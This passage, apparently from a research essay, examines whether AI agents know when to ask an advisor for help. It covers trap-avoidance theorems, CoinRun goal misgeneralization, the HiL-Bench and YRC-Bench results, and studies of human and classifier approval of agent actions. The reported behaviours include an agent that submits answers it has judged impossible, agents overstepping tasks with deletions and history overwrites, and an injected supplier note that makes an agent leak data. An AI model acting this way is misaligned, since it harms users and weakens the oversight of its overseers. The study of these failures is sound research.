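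A surgical robot advised by an excellent surgeon would already be very useful if it matched the surgeon while asking for help less and less often. But an agent that developers expect to outperform its supervisors could satisfy the same bound without ever becoming better than they are.

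## Whether trained networks know when to ask for help

The learner of Plaut and colleagues needs an exact measure of how unfamiliar a state is. A trained network has no such measure, but it might still show usable signs that it cannot handle a state reliably, such as similar probabilities for several actions or unusual activity in its inner layers. Researchers have tested such signs in video games, simulated robotics and language-model agents.

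### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and gaps to reach a coin. Trinh and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method, to train an agent on levels where the coin is always at the right-hand end. The agent gets 10 points for the coin and nothing otherwise. Plaut reports in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. If the coin is somewhere else, the agent jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall, avoiding monsters and gaps as skilfully as before.

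The agent could not have learned from training which goal was the right one, since getting the coin and reaching the wall earned the same points in every level. More varied training can remove the ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to make the agent collect coins anywhere. But the developer has to know in advance that the coin's position will change. An agent that asks for help when something looks wrong would not depend on this foresight.

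To test whether an agent can tell when to ask for help, Trinh and colleagues trained a second agent on levels with moved coins and used it as the advisor. At each step, the first agent either acted or let the advisor choose the action for that step. The researchers ran each rule for asking on 1,000 levels and compared how many points the agent earned under each rule when it asked for help on the same share of steps.

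Five of the rules use the probabilities that the network assigns to its possible actions, or the raw scores behind them, called logits. Under the simplest rule, the agent asks for help when the highest probability is below a threshold. The thresholds came from the training levels. For example, one was set so that the highest probability was below it on 20% of training steps.

All five rules did better than never asking for help, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. A threshold that would have triggered on 20% of training steps triggered on very nearly 20% of steps in the new levels, so the agent was hardly more hesitant overall than in training, even though it was now pursuing the wrong goal.

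Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD (support vector data description). It trains a separate network to map ordinary observations close to a single point, and the anomaly score is how far from that point a new observation lands. They applied it to the raw image and to the activity of the agent's second-to-last layer. Both versions earned more than the probability rules, though the raw-image version only barely did.

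Finally, they compared all these methods with an agent that asks for help at random, with the same probability at every step. This agent clearly outperformed the probability rules and did about as well as the detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work well because many of them come early in the level, before the agent has missed the coin. The detector that used the agent's inner layer also asked throughout the level, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

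### A coin that the network may not represent

The agent could have asked for help much more effectively in these levels. Trinh and colleagues trained two more policies for requesting help, this time directly on levels with moved coins, which a developer normally could not do before deployment. Both did far better than all the other rules, and also better than the advisor playing alone. The policy that received the image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that received only the agent's inner layer asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It asked near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

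Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin. The evidence is indirect, because the second policy might have failed to find information that was there. Training a simple classifier to read the coin's position from the layer would test this more directly. But the conclusion fits the agent's training, in which it could earn full points by running right and so gained nothing from noticing the coin.

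If they are right, no detector that relies on this layer can detect a moved coin, because the layer doesn't distinguish between levels that differ only in the coin's position. Detectors that use the image have a different problem, because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Plaut suspects that moving the coin is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually design such detectors to find.

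### Why a timer works in CoinRun

Plaut summarises a 2026 study in which Czempin, Trinh and colleagues repeated the comparison, but let the advisor keep control until the end of the level once the agent asked for help. The baseline is an agent that decides at random at the start of each level whether to hand control to the advisor. If it hands over 30% of levels, it gets 30% of the advisor's advantage over the agent.

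Two simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks for help when its highest action probability is low. Under the other, it asks with a fixed probability at each step. Neither Deep SVDD nor ensembles beat the baseline. If all the networks in an ensemble trained on the same levels, they may all have learned to run right.

One kind of random asking beats another because most of its requests come in levels that are going badly. If the agent asks with a probability of 0.5% per step, it asks in 39% of levels that would otherwise last 100 steps and in 92% of those that would last 500. Levels tend to end quickly when the agent reaches the coin by chance and to last longer when it misses the coin.

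Plaut points out that this works only because the wrong goal is harmless in CoinRun. The agent loses some time at the wall, and the advisor can then go back for the coin. If touching the wall killed the agent, it would often die before asking for help. In the Heaven or Hell problem, where the first move decides the outcome, an agent following the same rule would ask before that move in only one run out of 200. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

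The handover probably also explains why the low-probability rule did better than in 2024. An agent that asked for help at the wall used to get one step of help at a time, but now the advisor takes over for good, so asking late does little harm. The possible gains were also small, because average returns in the comparison ranged from about 8.2 to 9.6 points out of 10. Even without help, the agent must have collected most of the coins, presumably by running into them.

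### Nineteen environments and no advisor in training

Results from one game with one kind of change can't show which rules work in general. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called YRC-Bench, for "Yield and Request Control". The agent can hand control to an advisor and take it back. It can't see how the advisor makes decisions, and it never interacts with the advisor in training, because it has already mastered the training tasks.

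The results cover 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot-arm tasks. In each, the test tasks differ from the training tasks. In this version of CoinRun, the test levels differ from the training levels in difficulty, so it mainly tests whether the agent notices that it lacks skill, not whether it notices that it is pursuing the wrong goal.

Each request reduces the agent's reward by a fraction $\alpha$ of the average reward that the advisor earns per step. An agent that always asks keeps about 60% of the advisor's reward if $\alpha$ is 0.4, and none if $\alpha$ is 1. Danesh and colleagues score each method over a range of $\alpha$ values between 0 and 1 because users value an advisor's time differently.

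Every rule has a threshold or a probability that the developer must set without access to the advisor. To choose it, Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation on the training tasks, with the trained agent as the advisor and a half-trained version of it as the agent who needs help. The developer then picks the setting that works best for this pair. To make the simulation realistic, the developer needs to know roughly how badly the agent will do on the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues left out several environments where they couldn't match that performance closely enough.

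Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 policies. Methods tuned in this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments, but no single method came first in more than three, partly because many are close variants that split the wins. Asking at random with a tuned probability was again among the more successful methods. Rules based on action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD used its default settings rather than tuned ones.

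As in CoinRun, Danesh and colleagues trained a policy directly on the test tasks, with the real advisor, to find out how much better a rule for asking could do. Policies trained this way did substantially better than the candidate rules in 10 environments. Choosing among the existing rules by their test results made little difference, except in CoinRun and one other game. The main problem therefore seems to be that a threshold on a single number is too simple a rule for deciding when to ask. In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained policies did better when they received the raw observation than when they had only the agent's inner layers or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire uncertainty information that is easy to extract.

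These findings weaken the case for replacing the theorem's distance test with an off-the-shelf detector. A learned substitute might still work, since the policies with access to the test tasks did much better. But those policies learned when to ask for help by failing many times, which an agent facing traps cannot do.

### What a language model's probabilities reveal

Language models learn from a far wider range of data than game-playing agents do, and may represent many things that never affected a reward. Plaut knows of no systematic study of whether they learn wrong goals the way the CoinRun agent did. Such a study would be hard to set up because developers rarely publish their training data, so outside researchers can't easily tell which situations are new to a model.

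A simpler question is whether a model's output probabilities indicate when it is wrong. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) tested this with 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the highest probability a model assigned to any answer letter as its confidence. Plaut describes two ways this number can be useful. It can be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. It can also predict correctness, which only requires that it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

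A model's confidence can separate its right answers from its wrong ones even if the model is badly calibrated. For example, a model with a confidence of 0.9 in every right answer and 0.8 in every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but if it asked for help whenever its confidence was below 0.85, it would ask on exactly the questions it would get wrong.

Earlier work had found that models trained only to predict text are well calibrated, and better calibrated the more capable they are. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh found that models trained further as chat assistants are poorly calibrated at every level of capability. In both kinds, however, confidence predicts correctness, and predicts it better in more capable models. The further training seems to distort the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

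This result is more encouraging than the CoinRun results, because a developer with enough labelled examples can find a useful threshold. But it doesn't meet the requirements of Kosoy's theorem, because an agent with miscalibrated probabilities can't safely discard a hypothesis when its posterior is low. The test also used single questions with about four possible answers, so it didn't measure whether an agent working through hundreds of commands would notice that a question had arisen.

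### Tasks with something left out

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks know when to ask for help in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They work at Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Their benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. All the tasks come from existing benchmarks on which strong models already did well, but human annotators modified each one so that an agent could not complete it without asking for help.

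Each task contains three to five such gaps, which Elfeki and colleagues call blockers. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, such as the cutoff for "quick" in a request to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in southern California.

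The agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool uses another language model, which has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question is specific enough and concerns one of the gaps, the tool returns the answer. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant. Most gaps become apparent only as the agent works. When Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the text of the SQL tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 63% to 11%.

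They measure the quality of asking with a score called Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that concern a real gap, recall is the share of the gaps that it asks about, and

$$\text{Ask-F1}=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} .$$

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its score is 14.5%.

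Elfeki and colleagues tested four leading models of early 2026 with all the missing information supplied, and again with only the option to ask for it. They counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded (pass@3).

| Model | SQL, all information | SQL, must ask | SQL, gaps found | Software, all information | Software, must ask | Software, gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
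| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 15% | 72% | 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 23% | 64% | 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 60% | 88% | 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62% | 69% | 12% | 36% |

Across both domains, the models passed 75 to 89% of tasks with full information and 4 to 24% when they had to ask. Ask-F1 ranged from 19 to 62% on SQL tasks and from 28 to 42% on software tasks.

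The drop in pass rates understates how well the models notice gaps, because an agent must resolve every gap in a task to pass it. An agent that has an independent 62% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four in only 15% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts is 38%, which happens to be Claude's pass rate on SQL. The share of gaps found is a better measure of whether a model knows when to ask. Even by that measure, no model found more than 38% of the gaps in the software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models know so much about common engineering practice that they fill in plausible defaults without noticing they have made a choice.

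### Three ways to fail

Elfeki and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failed runs by type of error. They found three patterns, which differ between model families.

The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without detecting that information was missing, and they asked only one to two questions per task. In one run, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges in a database but searched for any badge. In another, it used a column after being told in its instructions that the column did not exist.

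Claude Opus 4.6 was more likely to identify a problem but often failed to act on it. When it couldn't ask for help, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an SQL task was impossible and then submitted an answer anyway. Elfeki and colleagues found this in 45% of the runs where it had pursued a wrong objective, though there were only 20 such runs.

Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, fewer than half of them on target. Being able to ask made it more likely to run a query instead of stalling, but many of those queries were wrong.

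Claude's pattern matters most for the theory because, in the theorems, the rule that detects a reason to delegate also triggers the delegation. A language-model agent can recognise that it is stuck and still continue without asking for help, so better detection alone may not be enough.

### Training and instructing agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found. They trained it on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks from each domain. Precision, recall and pass rate all improved. Training only on SQL tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and training only on software tasks improved its questions in SQL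 tasks, though these gains were smaller.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer between domains supports this, but the same team built both kinds of task, with the same types of gap and the same tool for asking. Each domain also had only thirty test tasks.

The reward for asking also doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. In a task with four gaps, a question about a new gap earns 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the question is about a new gap is above about 15%. That threshold is the same whether a wrong guess would produce an incorrect table or delete a table. To use this reward, a developer also needs a complete list of the gaps in each training task.

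Even without further training, instructions can change how much an agent asks. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on complete coding products, in which software supplies a model's instructions and tools. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 passed 3%. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user, but the agents hardly used it. In some products, the software discouraged or prevented questions once the agent had started to write code.

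Trinh and colleagues then added a separate tool for asking and tuned the instructions. Codex rose to 53% and Claude Code to 15%. Codex improved most when told that it must ask and would fail the task if it didn't, which raised its questions from 0.5 to 4.7 per run. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. No set of instructions was best for every product, and some that helped one made another worse.

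So GPT-5.5 could already recognise many more gaps than it asked about by default. But every task in HiL-Bench has at least three gaps, so the benchmark can't measure how often an instruction to ask would lead to needless questions in ordinary work.

Newer models do much better. Claude Opus 4.7 led an earlier version of Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, with a pass@3 of about 28%. A later ranking by Scale Labs has Muse Wonder 1.0 at about 80%, MuseSpark 1.3 at 67% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. If these figures are also pass@3, the best models have closed most of the gap within months. It is unclear from the scores whether the improvement came from better general judgment or from training on similar tasks. Two hundred of the 300 tasks and the recipe for the reward are public, which would make such training easier.

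### Gaps, unfamiliar situations and danger

HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices missing information, while the CoinRun experiments and YRC-Bench test whether it notices an unfamiliar situation. The theorems are about actions that cause permanent harm, and an agent that is good at noticing missing information and unfamiliar situations can still fail to recognize those actions. For example, an agent that has deleted thousands of test databases should ask before it deletes the live one, even if the command is familiar and the instructions are complete.

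A situation can also be unclear or unfamiliar without being dangerous. If a query leaves the threshold for pit stops undefined, somebody can correct it and run it again, and a new background in a video game is harmless. Plaut and colleagues can treat unfamiliarity as a warning of danger only because they assume local generalization, which nobody has shown for the detectors in these experiments.

The scoring also reflects this difference. In CoinRun, the worst outcome is zero points in one level, and the next level starts afresh. Pass@3 counts a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeds, so an agent that destroys the database in two attempts and succeeds in the third still passes. A measure of safety would have to count the worst of the three attempts.

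Agents also need to be much more reliable when mistakes can cause permanent harm. An agent that notices 95% of the situations where it must ask for help has only about an 8% chance of surviving 50 situations where failing to ask is fatal. Every model in the early HiL-Bench results noticed far fewer than 95%.

Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment, which Plaut also describes, with tasks that come closer to dangerous situations. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent works with simulated tools. Another language model scores each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The agents had no advisor, but some received an instruction that allowed them to quit. A short version of the instruction only mentioned this option. A longer one required the agent to quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out negative consequences of its possible next actions.

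Averaged over 12 models, the short instruction raised the safety score by 0.17 and the longer one by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.01 and 0.03. The safety gain was larger for the proprietary models, at 0.64 on average. These models could evidently detect some risky situations without special training, and acted on this when instructed to.

Bonagiri and colleagues did not test an instruction that only urges the agent to be careful, so the option to quit may not have caused the improvement. An average score also doesn't measure whether the agents stopped before the worst outcomes, because an agent could improve its average by quitting many slightly risky tasks and still carry out one that wipes a customer's records.

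## What the agent must assume about its advisor

An agent that quits a risky task does no further harm, but it leaves the task unfinished. If it delegates the risky step to an advisor, the work can continue, but the agent's safety then depends on the advisor's competence. Kosoy's theorem assumes this competence and doesn't require the agent to discover it. The advisor must be sane, meaning that it avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally, under every hypothesis the agent considers, not only in the real world.

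### One incompetent advisor on the list

The agent must assume that, under every hypothesis it considers, the advisor takes only actions that are safe under that hypothesis. The agent can then infer that an action is safe under all remaining hypotheses if the advisor might take it under each of them. This inference fails if even one hypothesis includes an incompetent advisor, because the advisor might then take an action that is unsafe under that hypothesis.

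Suppose a hospital agent decides whether to give patients a drug that would show any harm only after years. It starts with three equally probable hypotheses:

- Harmless: the drug is safe, and the doctor always gives it.
- Known poison: the drug is fatal, and the doctor never gives it.
- Unknown poison: the drug is fatal, but the doctor always gives it because nobody has noticed the danger.

The agent delegates the first patient because the hypotheses disagree about what the doctor would do. The doctor gives the drug, which rules out the hypothesis that it is a known poison. The other two hypotheses predicted this equally well, so each now has a probability of ½.

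If the agent draws "harmless" for the next interval, it gives the drug without asking, since the doctor might give it under both remaining hypotheses. If it draws "unknown poison", it plans to withhold the drug, finds that the doctor would never withhold it, and delegates to the doctor, who gives it. Either way, every patient gets a drug that the agent considers fatal with probability ½, and further advice can't change that probability.

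If the drug is harmless, nobody dies. The check stops a false hypothesis with an incompetent advisor from leading the agent into a trap, as long as the true hypothesis is on the list and contains a sane advisor. But the agent delegates in about half of all intervals and learns nothing from doing so until the first patients have survived for years. In the world with the unknown poison, the agent kills its patients, so no guarantee can cover every world on the list.

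Whoever writes the list must therefore rule out the unknown poison in advance. Expecting a human advisor to do this is a strong assumption. For example, doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women for years before anyone linked it to birth defects.

### What a learned world model leaves out

A neural network that learns from records of the advisor's work has no built-in link between advice and danger. Suppose one part of the network predicts the next state and another predicts the advisor's action. A standard training loss for one recorded step is

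$$-\ln \mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)-\ln v(a\mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the predicted probability of the next state $s'$ and $v$ is the predicted probability of the advisor's action. The loss rewards accuracy in each part separately. Nothing in it lowers $v$ where $\mathcal{T}$ predicts disaster, so in an unfamiliar state the network might predict both that an incision would kill the patient and that the surgeon makes it 30% of the time. Records of a competent surgeon also contain no fatal incisions from which $\mathcal{T}$ could learn.

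New advice doesn't create the link either. When Kosoy's agent sees the advisor take an action, it assigns zero probability to every hypothesis under which that action is a trap. A network that trains on the same observation raises $v$ for the action, but its prediction of what the action does may stay the same. If $v$ and the prediction share layers, the prediction may also change in either direction. A designer could penalise the network for predicting that the advisor enters traps, but would first have to find the traps in the learned model to calculate the penalty.

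### Why a softmax agent never delegates

Networks that choose among actions usually end in a softmax, which turns a score $z_a$ for each action into a probability:

$$v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}.$$

Kosoy's agent delegates only if some remaining hypothesis gives the intended action a probability of exactly zero. A softmax network gives every action a positive probability because an exponential is never zero, so an agent that models its advisor with softmax networks never delegates.

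In the recurring choice between $a$ and $b$, the agent delegated once and avoided the trap. If each zero in its models of the advisor is replaced with one in a billion, then with probability ½ the agent draws the wrong world, intends to take $b$, finds no zero anywhere and enters the trap on its first move. The fallback for an agent that has removed the hypothesis it drew also fails, because every action now passes as safe and the agent in Kosoy's pseudocode takes whichever one comes last in its list of actions.

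This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover a list of softmax advisors because an advisor who takes every action with positive probability isn't sane in a world with traps. Computers do round very small numbers to zero, which in 32-bit arithmetic happens when an action's score is about 104 below the highest, but then whether the agent asks for help depends on the number format. A designer could also use an output function that produces exact zeros, but then a single surprising action by the advisor could rule out every hypothesis at once.

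### Replacing zero with a threshold

The obvious fix is for the agent to delegate whenever some remaining hypothesis assigns the intended action a probability below a small threshold $\tau$. This changes two parts of the proof.

The limit on delegations still holds in a weaker form. With a threshold instead of exact zeros, an action by the advisor can no longer eliminate a hypothesis, only make it less probable. Kosoy's calculation compares a probability of zero with one of about $0.37\epsilon$. If $\tau$ is a tenth of that, each delegation still provides at least about two thirds as much information, so the agent needs at most about one and a half times as many delegations.

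Safety suffers much more, because the proof requires both the agent and the advisor to preserve long-run value at every step. Suppose the real advisor takes fatal actions with probabilities just below $\tau$. The agent's own actions are still safe, because it takes only actions that the advisor takes with higher probability, but each delegation carries a risk of up to $\tau$ for every fatal action available. With ten hypotheses, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, the original proof allows about 60,000 delegations. If each state has one fatal action, keeping the total risk below 1% requires a $\tau$ of about one in six million. The number of delegations also grows with the horizon, so for any fixed $\tau$ the bound eventually becomes useless.

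A developer could hardly verify such a small probability. To be 95% confident that an advisor takes an action less than once in six million steps, the developer would need about 18 million recorded steps in comparable states in which the action never occurs. If the advisor never takes fatal actions and only the network's estimates are above zero, delegation stays safe. But the proof also requires one hypothesis on the list to be exactly true, and in this case none is.

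### How long actions shrink epsilon

The other half of sanity requires the advisor to take an optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$. How easy this is depends on what counts as one action. For a language-model agent, an action may be an entire script or email. Suppose the advisor makes 100 small choices to produce it and gets each one right independently with probability 0.9. The whole action is then optimal with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000.

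The limit on delegations grows with $1/\epsilon$. In the example with ten hypotheses, lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to this value raises the limit from about 60,000 to about 240 million. The theorem's bound is even larger because it also includes the number of possible actions. Even if each of the 100 small choices has only two options, there are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible actions.

Even a flawless advisor can have a tiny $\epsilon$. If the advisor chooses evenly among a million equally good wordings, it picks each one with a probability of one in a million.

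The agent could delegate each small choice separately, which would bring $\epsilon$ back up to nearly 0.9, but then the advisor has to be ready to take over between any two words. Kosoy has acknowledged that an agent that acts quickly needs an advisor who is always available, while treating a longer interval as a single action adds an exponential penalty to the regret bound.

### Does the advisor need to understand the agent's world model?

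In an online discussion of Kosoy's research plans, another researcher asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. Whether an action is catastrophic can depend on facts that only the agent's world model contains. The advisor would then have to understand that model, and making a learned model understandable is an unsolved problem.

Kosoy conceded part of this. She thinks it is reasonable to assume that advisors act sanely when left to themselves, but not when they take over from an AI halfway through a plan. Even if the AI had acted exactly as the advisor would have, the advisor couldn't see the AI's reasons and so couldn't continue the plan.

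Kosoy's solution is to have the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning as it works, and to count the diary as part of the environment. An agent that does only what the advisor might do must then keep a diary too. The other researcher gave the example of an AI building a nuclear reactor when its advisor doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that the advisor wouldn't build one without first seeing an explanation, so the AI wouldn't either. She added that the idea still needs a formal analysis.

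The objection is too strong for an advisor who works alone. The theorem requires the advisor to act, not to evaluate the agent's ideas, and a surgeon can operate safely without knowing how a robot represents the patient. But the objection holds when the advisor and agent share the work, because the advisor must be sane in every state, including those the agent has created.

With the diary, the same problem arises when the advisor writes an entry. If a convincing but false explanation would lead the advisor to build an unsafe reactor, then writing it is an action that leads into a trap, and a sane advisor must have zero probability of writing it. But people often write false explanations in good faith. Diary entries are also long actions, so any particular good explanation has a tiny probability. The proposal identifies what an advisor would need at a handover, but a proof would have to assume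 that the advisor's explanations are never dangerously wrong.

### States that the advisor would never reach

Even without hidden plans, the agent can lead the advisor into an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the agent takes 30 actions in a row, each of which the advisor would take with probability 10%. Every action passes the safety check, but the advisor working alone would follow this path only once in $10^{30}$ runs. A surgical robot might similarly combine steps from several techniques, then hand over a half-finished operation in a state no surgeon has ever seen.

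Kosoy's theorem assumes that the advisor is sane in every state, so relying on the advisor can't cause harm, even in states it would rarely reach alone. A developer can check a real surgeon's competence only in operations that surgeons perform, so the surgeon's advice may be unsafe in unfamiliar situations that the agent creates. This risk is greatest where the agent is most useful, because the agent outperforms the advisor by regularly making good choices that the advisor rarely makes, and these can lead to such situations.

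Plaut and colleagues' agent, which only tries to match its advisor, is less exposed to this because it is almost as likely as the advisor to stay in states the advisor knows.

### Taking over, demonstrating, answering and approving

An advisor can perform the step itself, or it can demonstrate by showing the agent which action it would take in the current state and letting the agent carry it out. Both match the theorems because the agent sees what the advisor would do. However, a demonstration is equivalent only if the advisor would act that way itself, and a person describing a step may be less careful than one performing it.

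When the advisor answers a question, as the simulated colleague in HiL-Bench does, the agent learns a fact but still has to choose the action. The answer may rule out some hypotheses about the world, but it doesn't show that any action is safe. For example, an agent could learn that a customer's account is inactive and then wrongly conclude that it may delete the account.

Deployed agents usually work by approval, in which the agent proposes an action and a person allows or refuses it. Judging proposals takes a different ability from acting sanely, because the person must evaluate actions they would never have thought of taking. A refusal also gives the agent little information, since it rules out only one of perhaps a thousand possible commands, whereas a person who takes over supplies a safe one.

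Approval can have a guarantee of its own. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a general scheme in which a human controls what passes between an agent and its environment. In one example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. If the agent tries to step into a pit, the human keeps it in place and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The scheme treats the agent as a black box, so it would work whether the agent learns with a neural network or a table.

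To know which actions to block, the human must estimate the value of every action in every state. Suppose each estimate is within $\beta$ of the truth, and the human blocks every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the highest. The best action is never blocked, because errors of up to $\beta$ in two estimates can make it look at most $2\beta$ worse than another action. Any action that isn't blocked is at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one.

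Abel and colleagues state the same limit for the value of the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only single actions, and losing $4\beta$ at each of many steps can add up to a larger loss. The guarantee does rule out any trap that would lose the agent more than $4\beta$. But it requires the human to know roughly how bad every action is, while a sane advisor only has to choose good actions. The human must also watch every step, and the result does not imply that this work will decrease.

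### How reliably people approve actions

Recent experiments suggest that people are poor at this kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the actions it asks about. Most of these are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt partway through a coding session. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

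Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with its own automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But they still became less careful as the questions accumulated over a session, which is a problem for the theory because Kosoy's advisor follows a fixed rule that depends only on the current state. An agent that asks less often would help, though even the early figure is far too low.

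People did better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), in which 80 volunteers each approved or denied 12 requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying raw invoice rows into a file and asking to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request alone doesn't show the violation.

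The volunteers approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when they saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. A quarter of the volunteers saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action, and approved 24.2%. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the log and this summary was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero. Volunteers took longer with the better displays, with a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision instead of 16.

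Half of the requests in this study were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious, unlike someone who sees one dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. The improvement from the log supports one part of the theory, in which the advisor always sees the complete state, but an ordinary approval prompt shows only a small part of that state.

Letting users write rules in advance didn't solve the problem either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Others first wrote a rule for each type of action, and chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of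 the excessive actions they saw. For the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, the approval rate was 35% among people who decided on every action and 59% among those who wrote rules.

Going beyond the task isn't always a mistake. Nearly everyone allowed the agent to call the airport to confirm a flight, and some participants may have been glad to lose the timesheet. Yan added participants to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the rates themselves.

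These errors do lasting damage when an agent learns from approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that treats each approval as evidence of safety would become more confident as its advisor paid less attention.

None of these experiments measured how safely the same people would have acted if they had taken over. A tester who approves a command that wipes a disk would probably never have typed it themselves. The results are therefore strong evidence against using approval as a substitute for delegation, but weak evidence on whether people are sane advisors in Kosoy's sense.

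### Language models as advisors

A language model doesn't tire and can be available at every step. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its success rate didn't fall over a session. The testers caught only six of the commands it missed, so adding a human check would have raised the total to just 943.

The classifier did somewhat worse on mistakes that agents had made in real work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which it missed 17% of 52 actions that went further than the user wanted, while blocking only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their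 history.

The same tests are also relevant to Kosoy's diary. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the outputs of its tools. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on these real mistakes. The test set is small and the explanations may not have been the cause, but the result suggests that an agent's account of its reasons can mislead its advisor.

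This classifier approves actions but doesn't take over, and the company doesn't show that the classifier is more capable than the agents it checks. A stronger model that takes over from a weaker one would be closer to what the theorem assumes. In CoinRun, an advisor with better training improved the agent's results, but mistakes in that game had no lasting consequences.

A language model would also have trouble meeting the exact definition of sanity. If it samples from its full softmax distribution, every possible command has a positive probability, including the fatal ones. If it always picks its most probable command, it is sane only if that command is optimal in every state. Sampling only from the few most probable commands allows some imperfection, but all of those commands must be safe in every state the agent can reach, and testing a finite number of states cannot establish that.

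## Not knowing which mistakes are irreversible

A sane advisor never enters a trap, so a developer has to know what counts as a trap to check whether an advisor is sane. Kosoy's definition is exact, but few operators would accept how it classifies some real mistakes.

### What counts as a trap

Kosoy writes $V(s,\gamma)$ for the best utility obtainable from state $s$ with discount factor $\gamma$. If the agent takes action $a$ first, the best it can still get is

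$$Q(s,a,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)R(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s',\gamma)],$$

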